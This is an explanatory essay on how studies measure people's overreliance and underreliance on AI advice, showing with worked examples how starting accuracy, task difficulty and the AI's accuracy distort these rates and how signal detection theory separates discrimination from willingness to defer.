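# How AI accuracy, task difficulty and the choice of AI errors distort measures of overreliance and underreliance

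## What do overreliance and underreliance rates measure?

People overrely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they accept its wrong advice, and underrely on it when they reject its correct advice. Both terms are used in the study of AI-assisted decision-making, where a system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a physician may consult a program's assessment while reading a breast scan, or a bank employee may consult a program's forecast when deciding on a loan.

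People are paired with an AI in the hope that each will make up for the other's errors and that they will do better together than either does alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that, across 106 experiments, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working separately. Final accuracy alone does not explain this result, because a team can improve either by taking right advice more often or by getting better at spotting wrong advice. Researchers therefore sort people's decisions by whether the advice was right and compute an error rate for each group.

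### The course of a trial

In a typical experiment, a participant, usually a layperson recruited online, works through a dozen to a few dozen cases, called trials. For each trial, the researchers know the right answer and the AI's answer.

In the simplest design, called concurrent, the case and the AI's advice appear together and the participant answers once. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers beforehand. The screen showed photographs, technical data and the AI's advice. Each participant saw 16 cars from a pool on which the AI was right 75% of the time.

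In a sequential design, the participant answers twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict from a short profile (age, occupation, years of education and so on) whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction and stated their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. There were 20 profiles, and the AI was right on 15. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) added a step in which participants had to pick out the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted before they answered again, to check that they had read it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) sketch an experiment in which people go through all 20 cases alone before seeing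 the same 20 with advice. Most studies now use a sequential design. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used one and 4 used a concurrent design (some used both).

A concurrent trial doesn't show what the participant would have answered without the AI. A sequential trial records that answer, but asking for it may change the behaviour being studied. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that Buçinca and colleagues used a decision before the advice as one of three ways to make people rely less on wrong advice. Sequential and concurrent studies of the same task may therefore find different rates.

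### The two rates

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave participants batches of 20 remarks by tutors and asked whether each remark was effective praise for a student. The AI was wrong on 4 remarks in every batch. Here are invented results for one participant on a batch like this:

| | Advice followed | Advice not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| AI wrong | 3 | 1 | 4 |

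The bottom row holds the AI-error trials, in which the advice shown to the participant is wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of these trials in which the participant's final answer is the AI's wrong answer (3 of 4, or 75%). The underreliance rate is the share of trials with correct advice in which the final answer differs from the advice (2 of 16, or 12.5%). The participant is right on 15 of the 20 trials, 14 by following correct advice and 1 by rejecting wrong advice.

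The table doesn't show whether a participant with an overreliance rate of 75% was following the AI's advice. On those three trials, the participant may have had the right answer and dropped it when the AI disagreed, or may have been wrong from the start and found that the AI agreed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) makes this its main criticism of rates based on a single final answer. Without a measure of how people perform before the advice, researchers can't separate the effect of the advice from results that would have occurred anyway.

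### Eight combinations

Recording people's first answer, before they see the advice, resolves the ambiguity. In a task with two options, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The last column below shows how the same 20 trials divide among them.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | In the two rates | In RAIR and RSR | Trials |
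|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | advice followed | left out | 12 |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | left out | 0 |
| wrong | right | right | advice followed | raises RAIR | 2 |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | lowers RAIR | 2 |
| right | wrong | right | advice rejected | raises RSR | 1 |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | lowers RSR | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | left out | 2 |
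| wrong | wrong | right | advice rejected | left out | 0 |

The participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only one of the three trials that make up the 75%. In the other two, the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI.

RAIR and RSR are two scores that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* and tried out on people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) looks only at cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and is the share on which the person changes to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) looks only at cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, and is the share on which the person keeps the right answer:

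RAIR = (first wrong, AI right, final right) ÷ (all trials with first wrong, AI right) = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

RSR = (first right, AI wrong, final right) ÷ (all trials with first right, AI wrong) = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

A person who always recognised which of the two answers was right would score 100% on both measures, though Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this in practice.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four combinations in which the AI confirms the person's first answer. If all three answers agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats this point. If the person abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, it is doubtful that this counts as reliance. Schemmer and colleagues also see a large ethical difference between a wrong decision that the AI led someone to make and one the person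 would have made anyway.

The older rates keep all eight combinations, so they involve more labels. Casolin and colleagues list three naming schemes. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "appropriate reliance" in the first, "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. The word "over-reliance" in a paper therefore does not always refer to a bad outcome.

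### Notation for the rest of the argument

Four quantities describe how the 20 trials came out as they did. Starting accuracy, written h, is how often the person is right before or without advice. It needs two values, because the cases that the AI gets wrong may be easier or harder for people than the cases it gets right:

- h_w is starting accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong, here 2 of 4, or 0.50.
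- h_c is starting accuracy on cases the AI gets right, here 12 of 16, or 0.75.

The switch rate, written f, is how often people who first disagree with the AI change to its answer:

- f_w is the switch rate when the AI is wrong, here 1 of 2, or 0.50.
- f_c is the switch rate when the AI is right, here 2 of 4, or 0.50.

This participant switches to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong. With two options, f_c equals RAIR, and f_w equals 1 minus RSR. The notation leaves out cases where people first agree with the AI and then change their answer. This is usually harmless because, as Ma and colleagues observe, people tend to keep an answer that the AI has confirmed.

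Having more than two answer options complicates only f_w. A study by He and colleagues used logic questions with four possible answers, so a participant could start with one wrong answer and receive a different wrong answer as advice. Such a trial counts as a disagreement in their "switch fraction", the share of all disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer. It doesn't count towards RAIR or RSR, because both the participant's first answer and the advice were wrong.

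### One name, several definitions

Under the name of overreliance, researchers have counted different events and divided them by different totals.

Some studies measure overreliance by counting how often participants agree with wrong AI advice, and others count any wrong final answer on a trial where the AI is wrong. Ma and colleagues do the latter. In their task the two measures are the same, because there are only two answers and anyone who rejects the wrong one gives the right one. With four options, the measures can differ considerably. Suppose that on 4 AI-error trials a participant gives the AI's wrong answer twice, a different wrong answer once and the right answer once. Counting agreement gives an overreliance rate of 50%, while counting wrong answers gives 75%, because it includes the trial where the participant rejected the AI's advice but was still wrong. Such trials can be common.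 *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on hard questions, 61.0% of participants with one form of AI help adopted the suggestion when it was wrong, and those who rejected it were right only 28.9% of the time. Underreliance measures don't have this problem when a question has a single right answer, because anyone who rejects correct advice is then always wrong.

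The choice of denominator has larger effects. Mishra and colleagues report their results as shares of all trials. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict accepted wrong advice on 14.1% of trials and rejected correct advice on 24.2%, so underreliance was more common by this measure. However, the advice was wrong on only a quarter of the trials. As a share of the trials on which each mistake was possible, overreliance was about 56% and underreliance about 32%. Mishra and colleagues also report rates of this second kind, but a reader who compared only the first pair of figures with another study's rates of the second kind would be comparing different measures.

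Other totals depend on first answers. Raees and Papangelis divide both kinds of error by the number of first disagreements. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, puts overreliance at 1.7% of the times people were initially right, and underreliance at 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help. The narrowest totals are those of RSR and RAIR: trials with a right first answer and wrong advice for overreliance, and trials with a wrong first answer and right advice for underreliance. The error rates are then 1 minus RSR and 1 minus RAIR. Applied to the invented participant, four of these ways of counting give the following results:

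| Errors divided by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI-error trials; trials with correct advice | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| All trials | 3 of 20 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All first disagreements | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Trials with first right, AI wrong; trials with first wrong, AI right | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The last two rows count only the one acceptance that reversed a right first answer.

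When an AI writes text, there may be no answer to accept or reject. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed plans and drafts written by an AI, some with planted errors. Overreliance meant missing the errors, and underreliance meant correcting or doubting output that had none. These measures fit the same two-by-two table, with "noticed an error" in place of "rejected the advice".

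Other researchers test whether a person relies too much overall. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests for excessive reliance, and the invented participant fails only the first. That test is whether people accept advice more often than the AI is right. The participant accepts 17 of 20 recommendations (85%) from an AI that is right 80% of the time. The second test is whether people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The participant passes, accepting 75% of wrong advice and 87.5% of right advice. The third test makes the same comparison using only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. The participant passes this too, accepting 50% of both wrong and right advice.

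Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own, and call it excessive only if it exceeds the level that a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose. They object because judging reliance by outcomes can lead to contradictory conclusions, as it does in the example. The participant is right on 15 cases and the AI alone is right on 16, so the participant would have done better by following every recommendation, which suggests too little reliance. But three of the participant's five errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much. The rates are not enough to determine which conclusion is correct, because they are based on what happened on each trial and leave out what the participant could have known at the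 time.

### What confounding means here

Confounding, in what follows, means that a score changes although the behaviour that researchers want it to capture has not. The behaviour in question is how people treat advice, above all what they do when the AI contradicts them. (Guo and colleagues use the word for a related fault. In their view the usual definition mixes up two difficulties, knowing how often the AI is right and judging whether to follow it in the case at hand.)

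In the example, the overreliance rate can change even when the participant's tendency to give way to the AI does not. Suppose the four cases that the AI gets wrong are replaced with four that the participant finds easy, so that all four first answers are right. The participant still gives way in half of all disagreements, and so ends up with the AI's wrong answer on two of the four. The overreliance rate falls from 75% to 50%, and a researcher who had introduced a new interface in the meantime might credit the interface. The rate can also hide a real change in behavior. If the participant had started giving way more often, and did so on three of the four easy cases, the rate would have stayed at 75%.

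In Chen and colleagues' experiment, professional tutors and people recruited online judged one batch of remarks without seeing the AI's verdicts. On the cases that the AI got wrong, the tutors still scored an "over-reliance" of 52% and the online group 54%, because they made the same mistakes unaided. When they could see the verdicts, the figures were 66% and 76%. Chen and colleagues rightly use the batch without AI as a baseline. A concurrent study without such a baseline would have reported only the 66% and 76%, and most readers would have attributed those rates entirely to the AI.

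The overreliance rate is the right measure for a hospital that wants to know how often a faulty recommendation leads to a faulty decision, whatever the cause, provided that the cases in the experiment resemble its own. But researchers go wrong when they treat the rate as a measure of people's attitude to advice, or compare it across groups, interfaces and tasks as if only that attitude could change it.

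## Why do the rates depend on how good people are at the task without AI?

People who are bad at a task make many mistakes that have nothing to do with AI, and both rates count some of these as misuse of the AI. The formulas below use the notation above to show how much this matters. They hold for a task with two options, provided that people never change an answer that matches the AI's.

### Where the two formulas come from

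Take the trials on which the AI is wrong. A person starts with the wrong answer on a share 1 − h_w of them. With only two options, this is also the AI's answer, so the person keeps it and the researcher records an acceptance of wrong advice. On the remaining share, h_w, the person starts out right, sees the AI disagree, and switches at the rate f_w. Together:

overreliance rate = (1 − h_w) + h_w × f_w

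On trials with correct advice, a person who starts out right agrees with the AI and stays right. Underreliance can occur only after a wrong start, and only if the person then fails to switch:

underreliance rate = (1 − h_c) × (1 − f_c)

The invented participant fits both formulas: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 gives 75%, and 0.25 × 0.50 gives 12.5%.

Someone who ignores the AI never switches to its answer, so f_w and f_c are both 0. Their overreliance rate is then 1 − h_w, and their underreliance rate is 1 − h_c. If they are right on 60% of the trials where the AI is wrong, they score 40% on overreliance even though they never used the advice. In the batch that Chen and colleagues ran without AI, tutors scored 25% on underreliance and the online group 22%, though neither group had any advice to reject.

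Measures of appropriate reliance can have the same fault. Mishra and colleagues note that, in a two-option task, their measure equals the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. A person who ignores the AI and is right 90% of the time therefore scores 90% for appropriate reliance.

### The same behaviour at different levels of skill

Suppose that people switch in 20% of disagreements when the AI is wrong (f_w = 0.2) and in 30% when it is right (f_c = 0.3), and that their starting accuracy is the same in both cases. At a starting accuracy of 0.90, overreliance is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%, and underreliance is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. The table compares these rates with those at lower starting accuracies.

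| Starting accuracy | Overreliance rate | Overreliance rate if people ignored the AI | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 28% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 25% | 17.5% |
| 0.55 | 56% | 45% | 31.5% |

Overreliance doubles and underreliance more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom row, even though people in every row respond to disagreement in the same way. In the bottom row, four-fifths of the overreliance consists of answers that were already wrong before the advice appeared.

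Starting accuracy also affects how large an improvement looks. If a new interface halves f_w from 0.2 to 0.1, overreliance falls by 9 percentage points among people who start at 0.90, but by 5.5 points among those who start at 0.55.

Comparing both rates can help explain why two studies differ. Lower accuracy without AI raises both rates, while a greater willingness to defer to the AI raises overreliance and lowers underreliance. If both rates are higher in one study than in another, more deference can't be the whole explanation. The task may be harder, or people may be worse at telling right advice from wrong.

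### What RAIR and RSR leave in place

RAIR and RSR avoid this arithmetic effect. Everyone in the table above has a RAIR of 30% (f_c) and an RSR of 80% (1 − f_w), whatever their starting accuracy.

However, counting only trials with a wrong first answer (for RAIR) or a right one (for RSR) creates a selection effect, because the person's own skill decides which trials count. Imagine 100 cases on which the AI is right, 50 of them easy and 50 hard. When people miss an easy case, they recognise the AI's answer as better 60% of the time. When they miss a hard one, they do so 20% of the time. These percentages are the same for a strong and a weak participant:

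| | Easy cases first missed | Hard cases first missed | Switches to the AI's right answer | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong participant | 2 | 18 | 1.2 + 3.6 = 4.8 of 20 | 24% |
| Weak participant | 15 | 25 | 9 + 5 = 14 of 40 | 35% |

The two participants would behave identically on any given case, but the strong one seems more stubborn because nearly all of their misses are hard cases, on which the AI's answer is hard to recognise as right.

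The direction of the effect on RSR is less certain. A weak participant's right answers may come mainly from easy cases, which would make them easier to keep when the AI disagrees, but in a two-option task they also include lucky guesses. A participant who knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses the rest will get about 90 right, 10 of them by luck. A participant who knows only 10 will get about 55 right, 45 of them by luck. People have little reason to keep a guess when an AI contradicts it, so the weaker participant may score a lower RSR without being any more deferential about things they know.

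### Experiments that make the task harder

Difficulty may also change how people behave. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of working through a problem against what they gain by it. Harder problems take more effort to check, but accepting the AI's answer takes no more effort. People would therefore be expected to check less as problems get harder.

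Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. In their first experiment, 340 people recruited online had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI's suggestion appeared below the maze, and half of the participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. Half of the sample worked on 30 mazes, some easy (10 by 10 squares) and some medium (25 by 25), and the other half worked on 15 hard ones (50 by 50). The AI was right 80% of the time. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones, by an estimated 3.97 on the scale of the statistical model (95% credible interval 2.53 to 5.48).

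Part of this difference must be arithmetic, because Vasconcelos and colleagues chose the mazes in a way that made starting accuracy differ between the conditions. Six people first tried the mazes without AI. The researchers then dropped every easy maze that any of the six got wrong, and every medium or hard maze that all six got right.

Having four exits reduces this distortion. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted more than two options so that someone guessing at random would pick the AI's wrong answer 25% of the time rather than 50%. Suppose a person ignores the AI and misses 20% of the medium mazes. If the three wrong exits are equally tempting, they would choose the AI's wrong exit about 7% of the time. A rise in overreliance well above 7 percentage points would suggest a change in behaviour, but an estimate on the model's own scale can't be compared directly with that figure.

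In the same experiment, highlighting the path reduced overreliance on hard mazes (an estimated 1.74, with an interval from 0.89 to 2.76) but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones. If the highlighting had cut f_w by the same amount on all mazes, it would have helped least on the hard ones, as in the example of the new interface. People must have used the highlighting differently on hard mazes, or overrelied too little on easy ones for any help to show.

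A later experiment gives better evidence about behaviour because it kept the difficulty constant. Its 114 participants earned a bonus of 1 cent for each hard maze they got right in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus (an estimated difference of 0.93, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.46). The mazes were equally hard in both halves, so people must have put in more effort for the larger bonus. This doesn't show that they became more sceptical of the AI. For 50 cents they would probably have solved more mazes without it too, and solving a maze is also how one checks the AI's suggestion. Separating the effects of effort and scepticism would require a group that works without AI for the same bonuses.

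Researchers can also easily misjudge what makes a task hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. They saw no large effect and stopped early. At least 7 of 17 participants who had the hard version without explanations wrote that they skimmed, scanned or searched the text, so the extra paragraphs probably added little effort. Measuring people's accuracy without AI in each condition would have shown whether the longer passages were harder.

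Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, recorded first answers, which allows a closer look. They asked 258 people to choose the quickest and cheapest routes for three trips. Depending on the group, participants had to consider 4, 8 or 12 features, such as traffic and weather. They chose a route, saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. The AI was right on two of the three trips. These are the averages for each group:

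| | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's route after disagreeing | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| RAIR | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| RSR | 64% | 34% | 38% |
| Final accuracy | 79% | 58% | 61% |

With 12 features rather than 4, people accepted correct advice about twice as often and kept their own correct answers much less often, so they moved towards the AI whether it was right or wrong. Lower starting accuracy can't produce this pattern by arithmetic alone, because neither score includes it. The results are therefore better evidence of increased deference than a rise in the overreliance rate would be.

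The selection effect could still contribute. Salimzadeh and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, but this doesn't make the people who start out wrong comparable across groups. Someone who gets a simple trip wrong may be rushing, and may ignore the AI's advice for the same reason. On complicated trips, careful people start out wrong too, and they may pay more attention to the advice.

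Each participant also received only one wrong recommendation, so an individual's RSR could only be 0%, 100% or undefined. The averages depend on how researchers treat people with no qualifying trials. Entering a zero for them, rather than leaving them out, would lower RAIR most on the simple trips, where there are more people whose initial answers are never wrong.

The table also shows that the number of features is only a rough guide to difficulty, since final accuracy was no lower with 12 features than with 8. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023), an earlier review of 127 papers by the same researchers, found little evidence that experimenters had considered or controlled the complexity of their tasks.

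*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) reported that overreliance rose from about 0.02 to 0.38 as tasks got harder. The decision-makers were simulated agents, so the result follows from the rules the modellers gave them and can't show whether people check less on hard tasks.

The simulation illustrates how far the scores can diverge. On hard tasks with a good AI, the agents' RSR was only 0.045, so they gave up nearly every right answer that the AI contradicted. Yet overreliance was 0.119, lower than with a poor AI. In a two-option task, an RSR of 0.045 would mean that agents accepted more than 95% of wrong advice, so the simulation's overreliance score must use a different definition or divide by a larger total, such as all decisions.

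### Experiments that compare strong and weak participants

Without AI, Chen and colleagues' tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the online group 71.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though the paper describes the tutors as experts and the online group as novices. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how skill affects the rates. It is well suited to comparing the groups' behaviour, because differences in starting accuracy can't explain much of the gap between them.

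When participants could see the AI's verdicts, the online group scored higher on overreliance (76% against 66%) and lower on underreliance (13% against 21%), which is the pattern that greater deference produces. The formulas give a rough estimate of how much more the online group deferred, if the batch without AI supplies the values of h_w and h_c:

| | Estimated f_w | Estimated f_c |
|---|---|---|
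| Tutors | 30% | 18% |
| Online group | 47% | 40% |

These are estimates because nobody recorded a first answer on the trials with AI, and they assume that people would have done equally well without AI in each batch. The estimated gap in f_w is 17 points, but the gap in the overreliance rate is only about 10. The rate understates the difference in behaviour because people can give up a right answer only on trials where they start with one, which is about half of the AI-error trials here.

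He and colleagues compared people by how well they judged their own performance. Each of the 249 participants answered six logic questions with AI advice and then estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated had a RAIR of 27%, compared with 58% for those who estimated correctly. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own performance leads to underreliance.

The grouping itself produces some of this difference. Participants estimated their score after receiving advice, and He and colleagues compared the estimate with the actual final score. Someone who rejects correct advice gets a lower score, so is more likely to count as having overestimated. Basing the groups on unaided answers would avoid this circularity.

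A similar problem affects the results of a tutorial that showed people their mistakes. After the tutorial, RAIR rose from 24% to 36% among people who had overestimated themselves and fell from 68% to 45% among those who had underestimated themselves. Some of this change would have happened without the tutorial, because people selected for an unusually bad or good result on six questions tend to score closer to the average on the next six.

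The clearest contrast between strong and weak participants comes from *AI, Take the Wheel*, in which 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Strong teams tended to underrely and weak teams to overrely, while teams of middling skill had the best balance between the two.

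The study counts underreliance only if the team's first answer was wrong and at least one AI's output contained the right answer. It counts overreliance only if the team's first answer was right and at least one AI was wrong. A weak team therefore can't score badly just because it knows few answers.

The selection effect remains, and the study's figures suggest how large it might be. Teams that were wrong failed to adopt a correct AI answer 16.9% of the time when they were confident and 1.1% of the time when they were unsure. Suppose that half of a strong team's wrong answers are confident, but only a tenth of a weak team's. The underreliance rate would then be 9.0% for the strong team and 2.7% for the weak team, even if both responded identically at each level of confidence.

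The same mechanism could produce overreliance in weak teams. Teams abandoned 8.8% of the right answers they were unsure of, but only 1.3% of those they were confident in, and weak teams are probably unsure more often. *AI, Take the Wheel* attributes the strong teams' errors to overconfidence that comes with expertise. The contrast between teams doesn't establish this, though it may be correct. Strong teams' confidence may have been justified in general but misplaced on unusually deceptive questions.

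The published overreliance figure also departs from the study's formal definition, because it includes cases with no wrong advice to accept. Its denominator is the 666 cases in which a team's first answer was right. The two AIs agreed with each other in 421 of these cases, and both contradicted the team in only 62, so in at least 359 both AIs gave the team's own right answer. Including these cases lowers the rate, especially for teams whose AIs were usually right. Teams abandoned a right answer 12.9% of the time when both AIs contradicted it, compared with 1.7% overall.

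The teams also worked with AIs of different quality. Weaker teams chose their AI first in most rounds, and teams tended to choose the AIs that performed better. It makes sense for a weak team with a good AI to defer more often than a strong team with a worse one.

Finally, an overreliance rate of 1.7% on 666 answers is about 11 mistakes across nine teams. (The totals for the two rates, 666 and 998, add up to more than the 1,440 decisions that the study reports, so these counts may be unreliable.) Teams could consult the AIs only on questions they earned by winning a buzzer round, so weak teams probably had fewer such questions. For a team with 25 right first answers, one mistake would raise the overreliance rate by 4 percentage points.

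## Why do the rates change with the AI's overall accuracy?

A more accurate AI gives wrong advice less often. By itself this shouldn't affect either rate, because researchers compute overreliance only from trials with wrong advice and underreliance only from trials with correct advice. Someone who accepts half of all wrong advice has an overreliance rate of 50% whether the AI makes 10 errors in 100 trials or 40.

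The rates can still change through the quantities that do appear there. The cases that a better AI still gets wrong may be easier or harder for people, which changes starting accuracy. People may also defer more readily to an AI that is usually right, which changes the switch rates. The switch rates can change in this way even when all cases are equally difficult, and even when people use the advice as well as they can.

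### Shares of all trials

The puzzle doesn't arise for studies that report errors as shares of all trials, because those shares depend directly on the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, divide all trials into four groups. People accept right advice (correct adherence), accept wrong advice (wrong adherence), reject wrong advice (correct overriding) or reject right advice (wrong overriding). With each group expressed as a share of all trials, two identities hold:

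AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overriding

final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overriding

Wrong adherence and correct overriding, the two shares not included in the first identity, must add up to the AI's error rate. If people accept half of all wrong advice, wrong adherence is 5% of trials with an AI that is right 90% of the time and 20% with one that is right 60% of the time. Wrong adherence is four times as high with the less accurate AI, even though people are equally likely to accept wrong advice from both.

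Dividing by the number of initial disagreements, as Raees and Papangelis do, leaves a similar problem. Suppose people start out right on 70% of all cases and switch to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements. Switches to a wrong answer then make up 10% of disagreements with the 90% AI and 30% with the 60% AI, because the more accurate AI is wrong in a smaller share of disagreements.

Final accuracy also becomes less informative about reliance as the AI improves. Under Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, someone who accepts 70% of the advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time may be right anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time, depending on which advice they accept. If both figures are 90%, the range is only 80% to 100%.

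### Advice-taking as signal detection

The change in switch rates is easier to explain if we separate how well people tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from similar-looking noise, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who look for faulty AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) followed that approach to build a model of advice-taking.

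Suppose that the AI contradicts a person's first answer. The person forms an impression of how convincing the AI's answer is. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The person switches if the impression exceeds a certain threshold. Accepting right advice counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Berger and colleagues count both only when the person and the AI first disagree, so in a two-option task the hit rate is f_c, or RAIR, and the false-alarm rate is f_w, or 1 minus RSR. Two scores follow:

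d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first score, d', measures discrimination, or how far apart right and wrong advice seem to the person. The second, c, measures response bias. It is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it.

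Someone who accepts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice has a d' of 1 and a c of 0. Someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice also has a d' of 1, but a c of −0.5. The second person has a lower RSR (50% against 69%) but is equally good at telling right advice from wrong.

### How readily should people give way?

The best threshold depends on how likely the AI is to be right when it disagrees with the person. In a two-option task, they disagree either because the AI is right and the person wrong, or the reverse. Let p_AI be the AI's accuracy and p_H the person's starting accuracy. If their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement is:

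p_AI(1 − p_H) ÷ [p_AI(1 − p_H) + (1 − p_AI)p_H]

If a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time, the AI is right in 50% of their disagreements. If the AI is instead right 90% of the time, then in 100 trials it will be right and the person wrong on 27, and the person will be right and the AI wrong on 7. The AI is therefore right in 27 of 34 disagreements, or 79%.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's skill in working with AI, gives a rule for the best threshold. There the signal is an AI error, so a hit means correcting one. Turned round to apply to advice, the rule is to switch when an answer this convincing is more likely to come from a right AI than from a wrong one by at least this factor:

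(chance the AI is wrong ÷ chance it is right) × (cost of accepting wrong advice ÷ cost of rejecting right advice)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 1 for the AI that is right 70% of the time and 7/27, or about 0.26, for the better AI. With the better AI, a sensible person will switch even when its answer looks rather unconvincing, because its record outweighs that impression.

The next table applies the rule to a person with a starting accuracy of 70% and a d' of 1, who always uses the best threshold.

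| AI accuracy | AI right in a disagreement | Best c | RAIR | RSR | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 0.44 | 52% | 83% | 42% | 14% | 74.6% |
| 70% | 50% | 0 | 69% | 69% | 52% | 9% | 78.0% |
| 80% | 63% | −0.54 | 85% | 48% | 66% | 4% | 83.2% |
| 90% | 79% | −1.35 | 97% | 20% | 86% | 1% | 90.5% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, the overreliance rate rises from 52% to 86% and RSR falls from 69% to 20%, even though the person is still exactly as good at recognising wrong advice. The person also accepts fewer wrong answers, about 9 in every 100 trials instead of 15, because the AI gives fewer.

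If this person kept the old threshold when working with the better AI, the overreliance rate would stay at 52%, but final accuracy would be only 86.5%, which is 4 points below what the person could achieve and worse than the AI alone. The best available policy can therefore produce a very high overreliance rate.

Unlike the arithmetic effect of starting accuracy, this effect comes from a change in how people respond to disagreement, so RAIR and RSR change too. People use the advice just as well as before, given what they can see and know.

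Comparing people who work with different AIs can therefore rank them in the wrong order. With the 90% AI, a person with a d' of 2 and the same starting accuracy would have an overreliance rate of 56% at the best threshold, which is higher than the 52% rate of the less discerning person with the 70% AI.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person who can't tell right advice from wrong at all can't be expected to do better than the AI alone. If the AI is more accurate than they are, their best policy is to accept all its advice, which makes their overreliance rate 100%. Raees and Papangelis call such behaviour inappropriate because the user is "merely complying with the system". Accepting everything shows no discernment, but rejecting some of the advice at random would add errors. Guo and colleagues' benchmark allows for this by starting from the better of two policies, always following the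 person or always following the AI.

The conclusion changes if accepting wrong advice does about four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The best threshold for the 90% AI is then close to neutral again, and an overreliance rate of 86% would be far too high. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, so the rate alone is not enough to diagnose it.

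The calculation also assumes that people and the AI err independently. When they tend to miss the same cases, h_c replaces p_H in the terms where the AI is right, and h_w replaces it in the terms where the AI is wrong. The best threshold and the starting accuracy then both depend on which cases the AI gets wrong.

### How far people are from the best threshold

Berger and colleagues applied their model to ten earlier datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong.

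These averages imply a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and were reluctant to switch. Yet the AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. If both mistakes were equally bad, the best threshold for people with this d' would have been to accept about 91% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice. That would have raised final accuracy by about 4 percentage points but lowered RSR from 80% to 18%.

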